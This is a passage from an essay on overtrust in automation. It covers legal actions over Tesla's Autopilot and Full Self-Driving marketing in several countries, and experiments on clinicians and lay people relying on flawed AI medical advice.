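The department could win without identifying a single misled customer, because the question was whether the advertising would mislead a reasonable person who saw it. A class action on the Ninth Circuit's approach has a serious problem if some buyers never saw the advertising. If 95 of every 100 buyers read the Autopilot page, the other five have no claim based on it, and the only way to find them is to ask each buyer what they read. Electrek expected the department's ruling to help the class action, but the ruling doesn't establish which buyers read the misleading words.

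The class also wanted refunds, and the administrative judge had refused to order any because nobody had measured customers' losses. If the department had needed to prove financial harm, it might have lost too.

The plaintiffs might have found it easier to show that buyers had seen the disputed wording if their case had rested on the name "Full Self-Driving". Everybody who paid for the product had presumably seen its name, whereas some may never have seen the claim about hardware. Ehsan makes the general point that claims about material every buyer saw would be stronger. Tesla could still say that the sales page described the features and made full autonomy conditional on "validation and regulatory approval".

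Disclosures also had different effects in different cases. Tesla told Lin that its manuals and contracts made clear that the technology only assisted the driver. Lin replied that those documents described what the car could do at the time, while the plaintiffs objected to what Tesla said the hardware would eventually be able to do. In a separate suit by investors, the disclosures helped Tesla. On 2 December 2025, two weeks before the department's decision, the Ninth Circuit ruled against pension funds that had accused Musk of exaggerating the technology's safety. The judges noted that Tesla had said the system needed a "fully attentive driver", and concluded that Musk had claimed only that a driver with the technology was safer than one without it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025).

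So the same warning can be a good answer to an investor who says Musk promised a car safer than a human, but a poor one to a buyer who says the product's name promised a car that drives itself. The Key Largo jury instead considered whether Tesla's design and warnings contributed to one crash. None of these outcomes alone shows how much the names affect the way people drive.

### Rules in other places

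**Germany** lets associations sue over unfair advertising, so neither a regulator nor an injured buyer has to start the case. One association, the Wettbewerbszentrale, sued Tesla over its German website. In July 2020 the Munich Regional Court ruled that "Autopilot" and phrases about the car's potential for autonomous driving were misleading. The association had to show how an average consumer would understand the wording, but did not need to prove that anyone had lost money or crashed. Tesla appealed this first-instance judgment.

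**The United Kingdom** has gone further and made some marketing a crime, creating two offences in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The first reserves certain terms, which ministers choose by regulation, for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. The second covers communications likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can safely and legally drive itself. Neither offence requires an accident or a financial loss. The first is simpler to enforce because it is easy to check whether an advertisement uses a reserved term. The second can also cover a misleading photograph or slogan that contains no reserved term, and probably an executive's promotional post, but prosecutors would have to argue about how people would have understood it.

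In April 2025, after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, **China's** industry ministry told carmakers not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" when promoting driver assistance. Regulators can enforce a rule like this without commissioning a survey of how consumers understand the terms. But a company can comply and still suggest that the car drives itself, for example by showing a smiling driver with both hands behind the head.

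**Euro NCAP**, the European body that gives cars their safety ratings, can't ban anything, but it can deduct marks. When it began grading driver assistance in 2020, it marked down the Tesla Model 3 partly for the name "Autopilot", even though the car did very well on the technical tests. Euro NCAP doesn't have to prove harm or meet a court's burden of proof, but a carmaker willing to accept a lower grade can ignore it. European regulators have other ways to influence carmakers, and in October 2026 Claims Journal reported that Tesla was dropping its "Self-Driving" branding in Europe to appease them.

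In **South Korea**, an advocacy group called Citizens United for Consumer Sovereignty was preparing a complaint in early November 2026 to the Korea Fair Trade Commission, which had already opened its own investigation into Tesla's advertising. Claims Journal's *Tesla Misled South Korean Customers About Automated-Driving Tech, Consumer Group Alleges* (2026) reports the allegation that Tesla sold Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for about 9 million won ($6,700) to people whose cars could not legally use it. Only about 20 per cent of the Teslas registered in the country can use it, because they were built in the United States and a trade agreement recognises American safety standards. Most of the rest were built in Shanghai. In 2025, 99 per cent of the new Teslas sold in South Korea were ineligible, while Tesla promoted the software as "coming soon" and posted a video of it driving on Korean roads.

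The group wants a temporary order to stop the marketing, fines and a referral to state investigators. Its complaint relies on what Tesla advertised and what Tesla knew. Tesla's country manager told parliament on 8 October that the company had not formally asked the transport ministry to test the system, and Tesla applied for certification two weeks later. As in California, private lawsuits have been the harder route. A few days before the complaint became public, a South Korean court rejected a suit by owners seeking refunds.

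If the allegations are right, Korean buyers lost money because of a misleading description. But a driver can't overtrust a system on the road if the car isn't allowed to run it. False advertising and overtrust are separate problems. Advertising law punishes false claims, but it reduces overtrust only where those claims would have changed how somebody drove.

### After the names change

Tesla changed too much at once for California's order to serve as the missing experiment on names. It withdrew the product along with the name and changed how customers pay for the alternative. If crashes per mile fall among new Californian owners, the cause might be the wording, the different software, or the kind of person who pays $99 a month.

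The department judged Tesla's compliance by its marketing, and its February 2026 announcement includes no data on drivers. That is normal for an advertising case, but the regulator best placed to learn whether the remedy works has reported only that Tesla carried it out. A before-and-after survey of new buyers would have been cheap. Tesla could make a better comparison from its own driving data, but it has little reason to publish one while it argues in court that the department never proved the old names confused anyone.

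## Clinicians who were given wrong advice by AI

Medical researchers can test overtrust without putting patients at risk by having doctors read old scans with AI advice that contains planted errors, then counting how often the doctors follow it. A similar test of drivers, such as making a car ignore a parked truck on a public road, would be too dangerous. Many doctors follow the wrong advice, although their years of training and ability to check the scan themselves should help them do better than drivers. It is less clear whether descriptions of the AI cause this, or whether doctors who use AI do worse overall than doctors who work alone.

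### Twelve wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) explains that the category helps doctors decide what to do next but is not a diagnosis. When a radiologist loaded an image, the software appeared to evaluate it, then showed a heatmap of the areas that supposedly mattered. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

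| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers were correct about twice as often as the inexperienced ones. However, even these readers, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale, an error that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

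*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), reports that the readers believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but there was no AI and the experimenters had chosen the suggestions themselves. The readers' trust was therefore based on the label, a convincing interface, and ten correct suggestions in a row, rather than on long experience with a good system.

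Those ten correct suggestions were good evidence that the system was accurate. A system that is right 70 per cent of the time, as this one was over the next 40 mammograms, gets ten in a row right only about 3 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for a system that is right 95 per cent of the time. A reader who initially thought these two accuracy rates equally likely should therefore have favoured the higher one by about 21 to 1 after seeing the ten suggestions. The experimenters had in effect given the readers a misleading description of the system, using cases instead of words, and it was reasonable to believe it.

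It's less reasonable to keep believing it through 12 errors, but the readers had to spot those errors themselves, and they misread about a fifth of mammograms even with correct advice. The experiment also can't show how much the label or the early run of ten good cases contributed, because every reader got both. Measuring each effect would take one group without those ten cases and another with the same suggestions under a different label.

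### Does it matter that the adviser is an AI?

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether doctors respond differently to advice when it is labelled as coming from AI. The researchers recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor saw eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was accurate for six and inaccurate for two. Human experts produced all of the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

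Radiologists had a lower opinion of the advice when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Inaccurate advice made both the radiologists and the other doctors much less accurate, whichever label it had. About 28 per cent of the radiologists and 42 per cent of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. Gaube and colleagues describe these doctors as susceptible, but some would probably have missed the same problems without any advice, because several of the X-rays had problems in places that doctors often overlook.

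A later experiment, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave doctors only correct advice, again labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. These doctors rated the advice more highly when it had the AI label, whereas the radiologists had rated it lower. They were most accurate when the advice had the AI label and came with marks on the X-ray. The label may therefore have some effect when combined with other features, but doctors' opinions of AI advice vary too much to predict how they will use it.

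Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tested the effect of telling doctors beforehand how good or bad medical AI is. They used another simulated system and explicitly told the 92 radiologists that it was real. Some radiologists watched a video in which authorities on medical AI described its potential, some watched one about its pitfalls, some watched one about both, and some watched none. Each radiologist then rated both breasts in 15 mammograms, and the AI's suggestion was wrong for 8 of the 30 ratings. The videos made no significant difference. Across the whole study, 78 per cent of ratings were correct when the suggestion was right and 28 per cent when it was wrong.

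Of the medical experiments, this one comes closest to the AutonoDrive study, in which upbeat training materials changed how willing drivers were to eat at the wheel. But the 92 radiologists were split into seven groups, four to test the videos and three to test explanations. With about 13 people per group, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, and the researchers describe it as a pilot.

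Still, descriptions might matter less in a reading room than in a car. A name like "Full Self-Driving" can mislead people about their role, but a radiologist has to enter a category for every mammogram and so can't assume that the machine is doing the job. The mistake happens later, when the doctor sees a specific suggestion and looks for features that fit it. Gaube and colleagues suggest this kind of anchoring as an explanation for their results, and a suggestion from another doctor would cause it just as easily. If they are right, much of what looks like overtrust in AI is a general tendency to rely too much on advice, and a more modest product name would do little to reduce it.

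### From wrong cases to overall harm

A fall from 80 to 20 per cent sounds catastrophic, but it applies only to the cases in which the advice is wrong. The effect on all cases depends on how many of those there are. Let *e* be the share of cases with wrong advice, *R* the doctor's accuracy when the advice is right, and *W* the doctor's accuracy when it is wrong. Then

overall accuracy = (1 − *e*) × *R* + *e* × *W*.

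For the inexperienced readers in the mammography experiment, *R* was 79.7 per cent and *W* was 19.8 per cent. At the experiment's error rate of 30 per cent, their overall accuracy is about 62 per cent. If only 5 per cent of the suggestions were wrong, it would be about 77 per cent. For the very experienced readers, the figures are 71 and 80 per cent. An AI that is wrong 5 per cent of the time therefore lowers either group's accuracy by only two or three percentage points compared with an AI that is never wrong.

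The calculation assumes that *W* stays the same when errors become rare, but a radiologist who has seen no bad suggestion for a month might resist the next one less often than these readers did. The 5 per cent figures could therefore be a little optimistic, though even if *W* fell to zero, the inexperienced readers would lose only one more point.

None of this says whether the readers would have been better off alone. Suppose an inexperienced reader gets 70 per cent of mammograms right without help. At an error rate of 5 per cent the AI is then worth about 7 points. If the same reader would get 78 per cent right without help, the AI does slight harm. With *U* for accuracy without AI, the advice breaks even when

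*e* = (*R* − *U*) ÷ (*R* − *W*).

For the inexperienced readers, this gives an error rate of 16 per cent if *U* is 70 per cent, but only 3 per cent if *U* is 78 per cent. Dratsch and colleagues report no unaided readings, so their experiment shows that readers did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they did worse with this AI than without it.

With the other simulated system, radiologists could choose whether to open the AI's suggestion. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found that 65 per cent of ratings were correct when the radiologists opened it and 61 per cent when they didn't, although more than a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. The suggestions may have helped slightly overall, but the radiologists chose when to look, so the two sets of ratings may have differed in difficulty.

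Measuring how clinicians perform without AI also helps show how many of their mistakes to attribute to it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI, and some of the AI's marks were false alarms. With the AI, inexperienced readers found something suspicious in 23 of 30 readings of the scans with false alarms. Working alone, they had found something suspicious in 11 of 30 readings of the same scans, so the AI accounts for about 12 of the 23.

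In the same study, the very experienced readers gave 19 unremarkable ratings out of 30 both with and without the false alarms. Experience seems to have protected them completely, whereas it protected people only partly in the mammography experiment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, reports a result closer to the aneurysm one. Misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases, while advanced residents' accuracy held steady. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, however, found no significant difference by experience. These studies are all small and use different tasks. Most of the evidence suggests that experience protects clinicians, but a hospital would be unwise to rely on it.

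### Cancers the AI missed

Most of these errors are commission errors, in which doctors follow wrong advice. Doctors can also make omission errors, such as missing a cancer when a screening AI fails to mark it and so gives them no suggestion to question.

In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 mammography examinations both with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. With the AI, the readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

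This is better evidence of harm than the experiment with 12 wrong suggestions, because it compares the same readers' performance with and without AI. It also shows how the harm came about. Often the readers seem not to have examined the tumour properly, rather than studying it and then deferring to the machine. A rule that doctors must justify disagreeing with the AI would not help with this kind of error, because the doctor never gets as far as disagreeing.

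The researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors. In real screening an all-clear is nearly always right, so a reader who spends less time on unmarked images may be using that time well elsewhere. It takes a trial with real patients to find out whether the cancers missed this way outnumber the additional ones found.

### Trained physicians and a language model

A suggested BI-RADS category is a single number, but a language model can give a differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against each possibility, and a plan, all in confident prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians who had learned about language models would catch the models' errors.

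The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose the patients in six written cases. They could use conventional resources and could also consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were offered the model's original recommendations, while the other half were offered a version in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnosis, the use of evidence and the proposed next steps.

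Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 8 to 20. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. Roughly 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, so the physicians with flawed advice had not stopped using it.

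These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the formula implies that the physicians given planted errors scored about 62 per cent on the other three, 23 points below the control group. If the advice were wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the average score would fall by only about one point. As with the mammograms, that small average loss would include a few patients who did much worse.

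Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, and untrained physicians might have done worse. It does show that 20 hours of accurate information about a system's weaknesses was not enough to protect people from them. Training did not prevent the Tempe crash either, but the operator there wasn't watching, whereas the physicians made their errors while working on the problem.

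This study also had no unaided group, and an earlier trial by the same team provides only part of the missing comparison. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with AI training completed a similar set of cases. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4 per cent, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6 per cent.

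Scores from the two trials can't be compared directly, because physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent in the trial with planted errors and 71.4 per cent in the other. The cases, the participants or the way they used the model must have differed. The 73.3 per cent scored with planted errors and the 42.6 per cent scored without a model therefore don't show that a model with errors in half its cases is better than no model. The comparison does make it plausible that the physicians given planted errors gained a lot from the model overall, and that they trusted it partly for this reason, since a tool that greatly improves someone's score on most cases gives them little reason to doubt it on the next one.

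### Explanations

If doctors can't tell good advice from bad, one possible remedy is for the system to show its reasons. US regulatory guidance has asked developers to do this. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this remedy on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states.

The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They first saw two patients without AI, as a baseline, and then six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one biased model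 that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

| Condition | Change from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

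The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Heatmaps reduced that loss by only about 2 points, a difference that could easily be chance. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a moderate benefit is still possible. According to The Hospitalist, the loss was mostly in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

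Because this study has a baseline, a break-even point can also be calculated from its results. Without heatmaps, the gain from the standard model and the loss from the biased one would cancel out if about one in five predictions came from the biased model. A hospital whose patients rarely trigger the bias would still benefit on average, but its patients over 80 could be worse off than with no AI.

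The researchers had expected the heatmaps to help because they made the bias obvious by highlighting areas that had nothing to do with the disease, such as places where the X-ray showed an old patient's low bone density. But a clinician has to know what a heatmap means and treat it as a possible reason for doubt. Otherwise, they may take the coloured patches as a sign that the software has examined the X-ray thoroughly. Sánchez makes a similar point that explanations generated after a prediction can raise trust without helping anyone tell right output from wrong. Such an explanation has the same effect as a flattering description of the system.

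Heatmaps may help specialists more. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on six breast radiologists who read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps. The researchers had shifted 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category. According to the article, heatmaps cut the rate of automation bias among junior readers from 41.7 to 20.0 per cent. But there were only two junior readers, and everyone used the heatmaps in the last round, after seeing the same mammograms twice. They may have remembered some of the mammograms despite breaks of at least a month between rounds. In the larger study of 92 radiologists, heatmaps made no significant difference, even though a senior radiologist had drawn them by hand.

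### Doubted advice and ignored advice

Clinicians sometimes accept advice they don't much trust. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 people, 59 of them nurses, reviewed 21 short cases, each with an AI recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was correct.

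The clinicians trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. They also rejected 16 per cent of the correct ones. Overall, they made the right choice about two-thirds of the time, compared with 48 per cent if they had accepted every recommendation. So they could tell good recommendations from bad to some extent, but many of their doubts weren't strong enough to make them reject the advice.

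Here participants overrelied on the AI more than they overtrusted it. Perhaps they had no better answer, since nurses don't usually make these diagnoses. They evaluated recommendations but weren't tested on whether they could diagnose the patients themselves. They also came from an online panel with self-reported professions, and some had only 45 seconds per case. But the same thing could happen on a ward if a tired doctor vaguely doubts a recommendation and has no alternative.

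Some doctors instead reject correct advice from AI. Küper and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 223 dermatologists who classified images of skin lesions with AI support. When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only about 10 per cent of the time (139 of 1,384 cases). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer about 86 per cent of the time. The AI raised their average accuracy by only about one percentage point.

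These dermatologists did make commission errors, abandoning a correct answer in about one in seven of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it. But their far larger failing was ignoring good advice, so a campaign against overtrust might have made their performance worse. If they had followed the AI more readily, they would have corrected more of their own mistakes but also accepted more of the AI's.

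A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, supports the same conclusion. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference well within chance, although GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent on the same cases. Nobody measured why access to GPT-4 helped the physicians so little. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression.

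It is unclear why the dermatologists resisted advice that radiologists in other studies followed. One difference is that the dermatologists had settled on an answer before they saw the AI's, and people tend to stick with an answer they have already given. Dermatologists who were generally more inclined to trust technology also relied more on the AI, while those with more medical experience relied on it less. Automation bias varies among doctors, who can trust AI too much or too little depending on the task, whether they decide before seeing its advice, and their own attitudes and experience.

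### Screening in practice

All of these experiments took place outside the clinic, and most included far more AI errors than a hospital would tolerate. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI in an actual breast-screening programme. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists without AI, which is the standard procedure. Sánchez summarises the trial's three main analyses.

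Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44 per cent less reading work. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so the higher detection rate did not come with a higher rate of false alarms. The trial also counted interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds and include cancers readers missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the AI group did at least as well. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without.

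These results are consistent with the reader experiments. A trial like MASAI compares overall accuracy with and without AI at the system's real error rate, which the mammography experiment could not do. That overall accuracy already reflects any cancers that radiologists overlooked because the AI had not marked them.

An average gain can hide a loss of this kind. Suppose that the AI fails to mark a cancer in one woman per 1,000, and that readers would find 71 per cent of such cancers alone and 39 per cent with AI, as in the eye-tracking study. Readers using the AI would then miss about 0.3 more cancers per 1,000 women. The trial's gain was 1.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women, even after any such losses. Automation bias could therefore be real but much smaller than the benefit, and it would still be worth reducing because the gain could then be larger.

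MASAI is far stronger evidence about the effect on patients than any of the experiments with planted errors, but it tested one AI system in one country's screening programme. Its results are good evidence for another hospital only if that hospital's AI system and patients are similar. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

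AI has also helped in colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark possible ones on the live video. Sánchez reports that in a trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients with the software and 40.4 per cent without it. In both colonoscopy and mammography, the AI points to a place that the doctor can check at a glance. Sánchez suggests that this could explain why AI helps more in these tasks than in open-ended diagnosis, where checking an answer takes nearly as much thought as producing one. Nobody has tested the idea directly, but it accounts for the effort of checking better than an explanation based on trust alone.

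### Colonoscopies without the AI

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined doctors' own ability after they had got used to working with AI. It looked at four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI into routine practice, and compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after it. All were done without AI by 19 experienced doctors.

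These doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent afterward when working without it. The fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. As Sánchez points out, the study was not randomised, and the season or the mix of patients could have changed between the two periods. Three months is also too short to show that a loss of skill lasts. Almost no other study has shown this effect so far, but the result is a reason to look for it elsewhere.

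This loss of skill is a different problem from overtrust, although many people would group them together. A doctor who overtrusts an AI does worse because of its wrong advice or what it fails to mark. No AI was running in these colonoscopies, so there was no advice to accept and no false all-clear. A doctor who judges the software's reliability accurately could still lose skill through lack of practice, and one who trusts it far too much could keep every skill. Researchers have to look at cases in which the AI is wrong to detect overtrust, and take the AI away to detect a loss of skill.

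The doctors in the Polish study may not have lost skill either. They may have fallen into the habit of waiting for a mark on the screen, which would be closer to how the readers in the eye-tracking study behaved. It is impossible to tell which happened from the detection rate alone. A habit like that could disappear in a week, whereas a loss of skill might need retraining.

The two problems can make each other worse. A doctor with less skill catches fewer of the AI's errors, so checking its advice is less useful. Loss of skill also makes the AI look better when it is compared with unaided doctors. For example, if the inexperienced mammogram readers would get 70 per cent right alone, an AI that is wrong 20 per cent of the time would do harm by bringing them down to about 68 per cent. If years of use then lowered their unaided accuracy to 64 per cent, while their accuracy with the AI stayed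 the same, a new comparison would show a gain of about 4 points from the AI, even though the AI had not improved.

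## Patients and the public asking chatbots for medical advice

More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). A radiologist who gets wrong advice from an AI can look at the scan again, but a patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain usually doesn't know enough to judge the answer. Checking it properly means phoning a doctor or spending a night in an emergency department, so patients may accept the answer even if they don't think especially highly of the chatbot.

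### Telling good answers from bad

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how lay people judge AI-generated medical answers from the text alone. They took 150 questions that patients had put to doctors on HealthTap, a telemedicine site, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the GPT-3 answers, and the researchers used the ratings to sort 56 per cent into a high-accuracy group and 44 per cent into a low-accuracy group. They then ran three online experiments with about 100 people each. Every participant read ten questions with answers, drawn from a set of 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy GPT-3 answers and 30 low-accuracy GPT-3 answers.

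In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. In the second, participants imagined being the patient and rated the answers without knowing their source.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source guessed correctly | 50% | 53% | 50% |
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
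| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People guessed whether an answer came from a doctor or an AI with about the accuracy of chance, and were roughly as confident when wrong as when right. They rated the high-accuracy AI answers as significantly more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers, but the differences in their willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance. Trust was only 0.2 points lower for AI answers that physicians doubted than for those they endorsed, so it barely varied with accuracy.

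An answer went into the "low accuracy" group even if three physicians marked it "maybe" accurate and the fourth marked it "yes", so some of these answers may have been vague rather than dangerous. Other physicians, who rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing who had written them, found no significant difference in accuracy. It was therefore reasonable for participants to rate the AI about as highly as the doctors, but they failed to tell its better answers from its worse ones. Participants were mostly under 50, weren't ill, and saw a single reply instead of a conversation.

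The third experiment tested the effect of a description. Participants were told that a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI had written all the answers, regardless of who had actually written them. The label made little difference overall. People trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they were labelled as a doctor's than when they were labelled as an AI's, but the label had no such effect on low-accuracy answers. Calling the source an AI, if anything, reduced trust. People trusted the low-accuracy answers because they were clearly written and looked like the high-accuracy ones.

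### The Oxford trial

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 1,298 British adults had to get medical answers as well as rate them. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain (The Express Tribune, 2026). Participants had to name the likely condition and decide what to do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any other method they chose, mostly a search engine.

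The models did far better alone than with people. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that models given the whole scenario identified the right condition 94.9 per cent of the time, while participants using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time. The control group was right more than 40 per cent of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The models alone chose the right next step about 56 per cent of the time and people using them about 44 per cent, which was no better than the control group. Even without users, the models were much worse at choosing what to do, which is mostly what a sick person at home needs to know, than at identifying the condition.

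Bean and colleagues found three problems in how users and models communicated. Users often didn't know which facts the model needed, and tended to supply them a little at a time. The models gave very different answers to slightly different wordings. Their replies also mixed good and bad suggestions that users struggled to tell apart, so some people ignored a correct diagnosis the model had given them.

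Two participants given the same scenario, a bleed on the brain, told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised immediate medical attention. The other described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room, advice that could have killed a real patient. A doctor would have asked whether the pain came on suddenly.

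Dividing the participants' score of 34.5 per cent by the models' 94.9 per cent suggests that only about 36 per cent of the diagnoses the models could have made ended up in the participants' answers. For a diagnosis to get there, the user had to give the model enough information to identify the condition, then pick it out of the reply. If the two steps were equally reliable, each succeeded about 60 per cent of the time. With the same losses, a model with perfect medical knowledge would have raised the participants' score only from 34.5 to about 36 per cent.

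The trial is weaker evidence of overtrust than its headlines suggest, because its totals combine two kinds of error. Someone who rests in a dark room on GPT-4o's advice makes a commission error, while someone who ignores a correct diagnosis relies on the model too little. Participants were also acting out somebody else's symptoms, whereas a person in pain can describe it without a script. The trial does establish that a patient's trust should match the reliability of a person and a model together, which for these models, all from 2024, was about a third of the figure for the model alone.

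### What an exam score leaves out

Developers and journalists often describe medical chatbots by their exam results. GPT-4, for instance, beat the passing score on official practice material for the US medical licensing exam by more than 20 points, according to a study that Shekar and colleagues cite. Such a score can be true and still mislead a buyer, just as a correct accuracy figure can when it was measured on the wrong group of patients.

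Whoever writes an exam question has already decided which facts matter, put them in medical language and left out the patient's own theory of the cause. Much of a doctor's skill goes into turning a patient's account into a case like this. In a 1975 outpatient study cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, doctors reached the eventually accepted diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients after reading the referral letter and taking a history. Exam questions therefore skip a large part of diagnosis, which a worried person describing symptoms piecemeal to a chatbot has to do alone.

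OpenAI partly agrees. It evaluates the model behind ChatGPT Health with HealthBench, a test it built with practising physicians, and contrasts this with "exam-style questions or generic accuracy checks". Physicians write a separate marking scheme for each conversation, with criteria such as whether the reply urges the right level of care. This tests a reply better than a multiple-choice question does. But HealthBench still grades only what the model writes, and in the Oxford trial much of the problem was what people typed and how they interpreted the answer.

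### Emergencies and ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT for health questions and medical records. By 23 February, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York had published an independent test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to get 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

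ChatGPT Health recommended a level of care below the emergency department in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52 per cent. News coverage concentrated on this figure, which comes from only two medical situations, each written with and without test results. They were a worsening asthma attack, which accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a supplementary set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets gives an error rate of 17 per cent, but both rates depend on how many hard cases the researchers chose to write.

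A patient would have found it hard to judge the explanations that came with the asthma answers. One response correctly described raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A lay reader would probably find that reassuring because the response appears to account for the danger.

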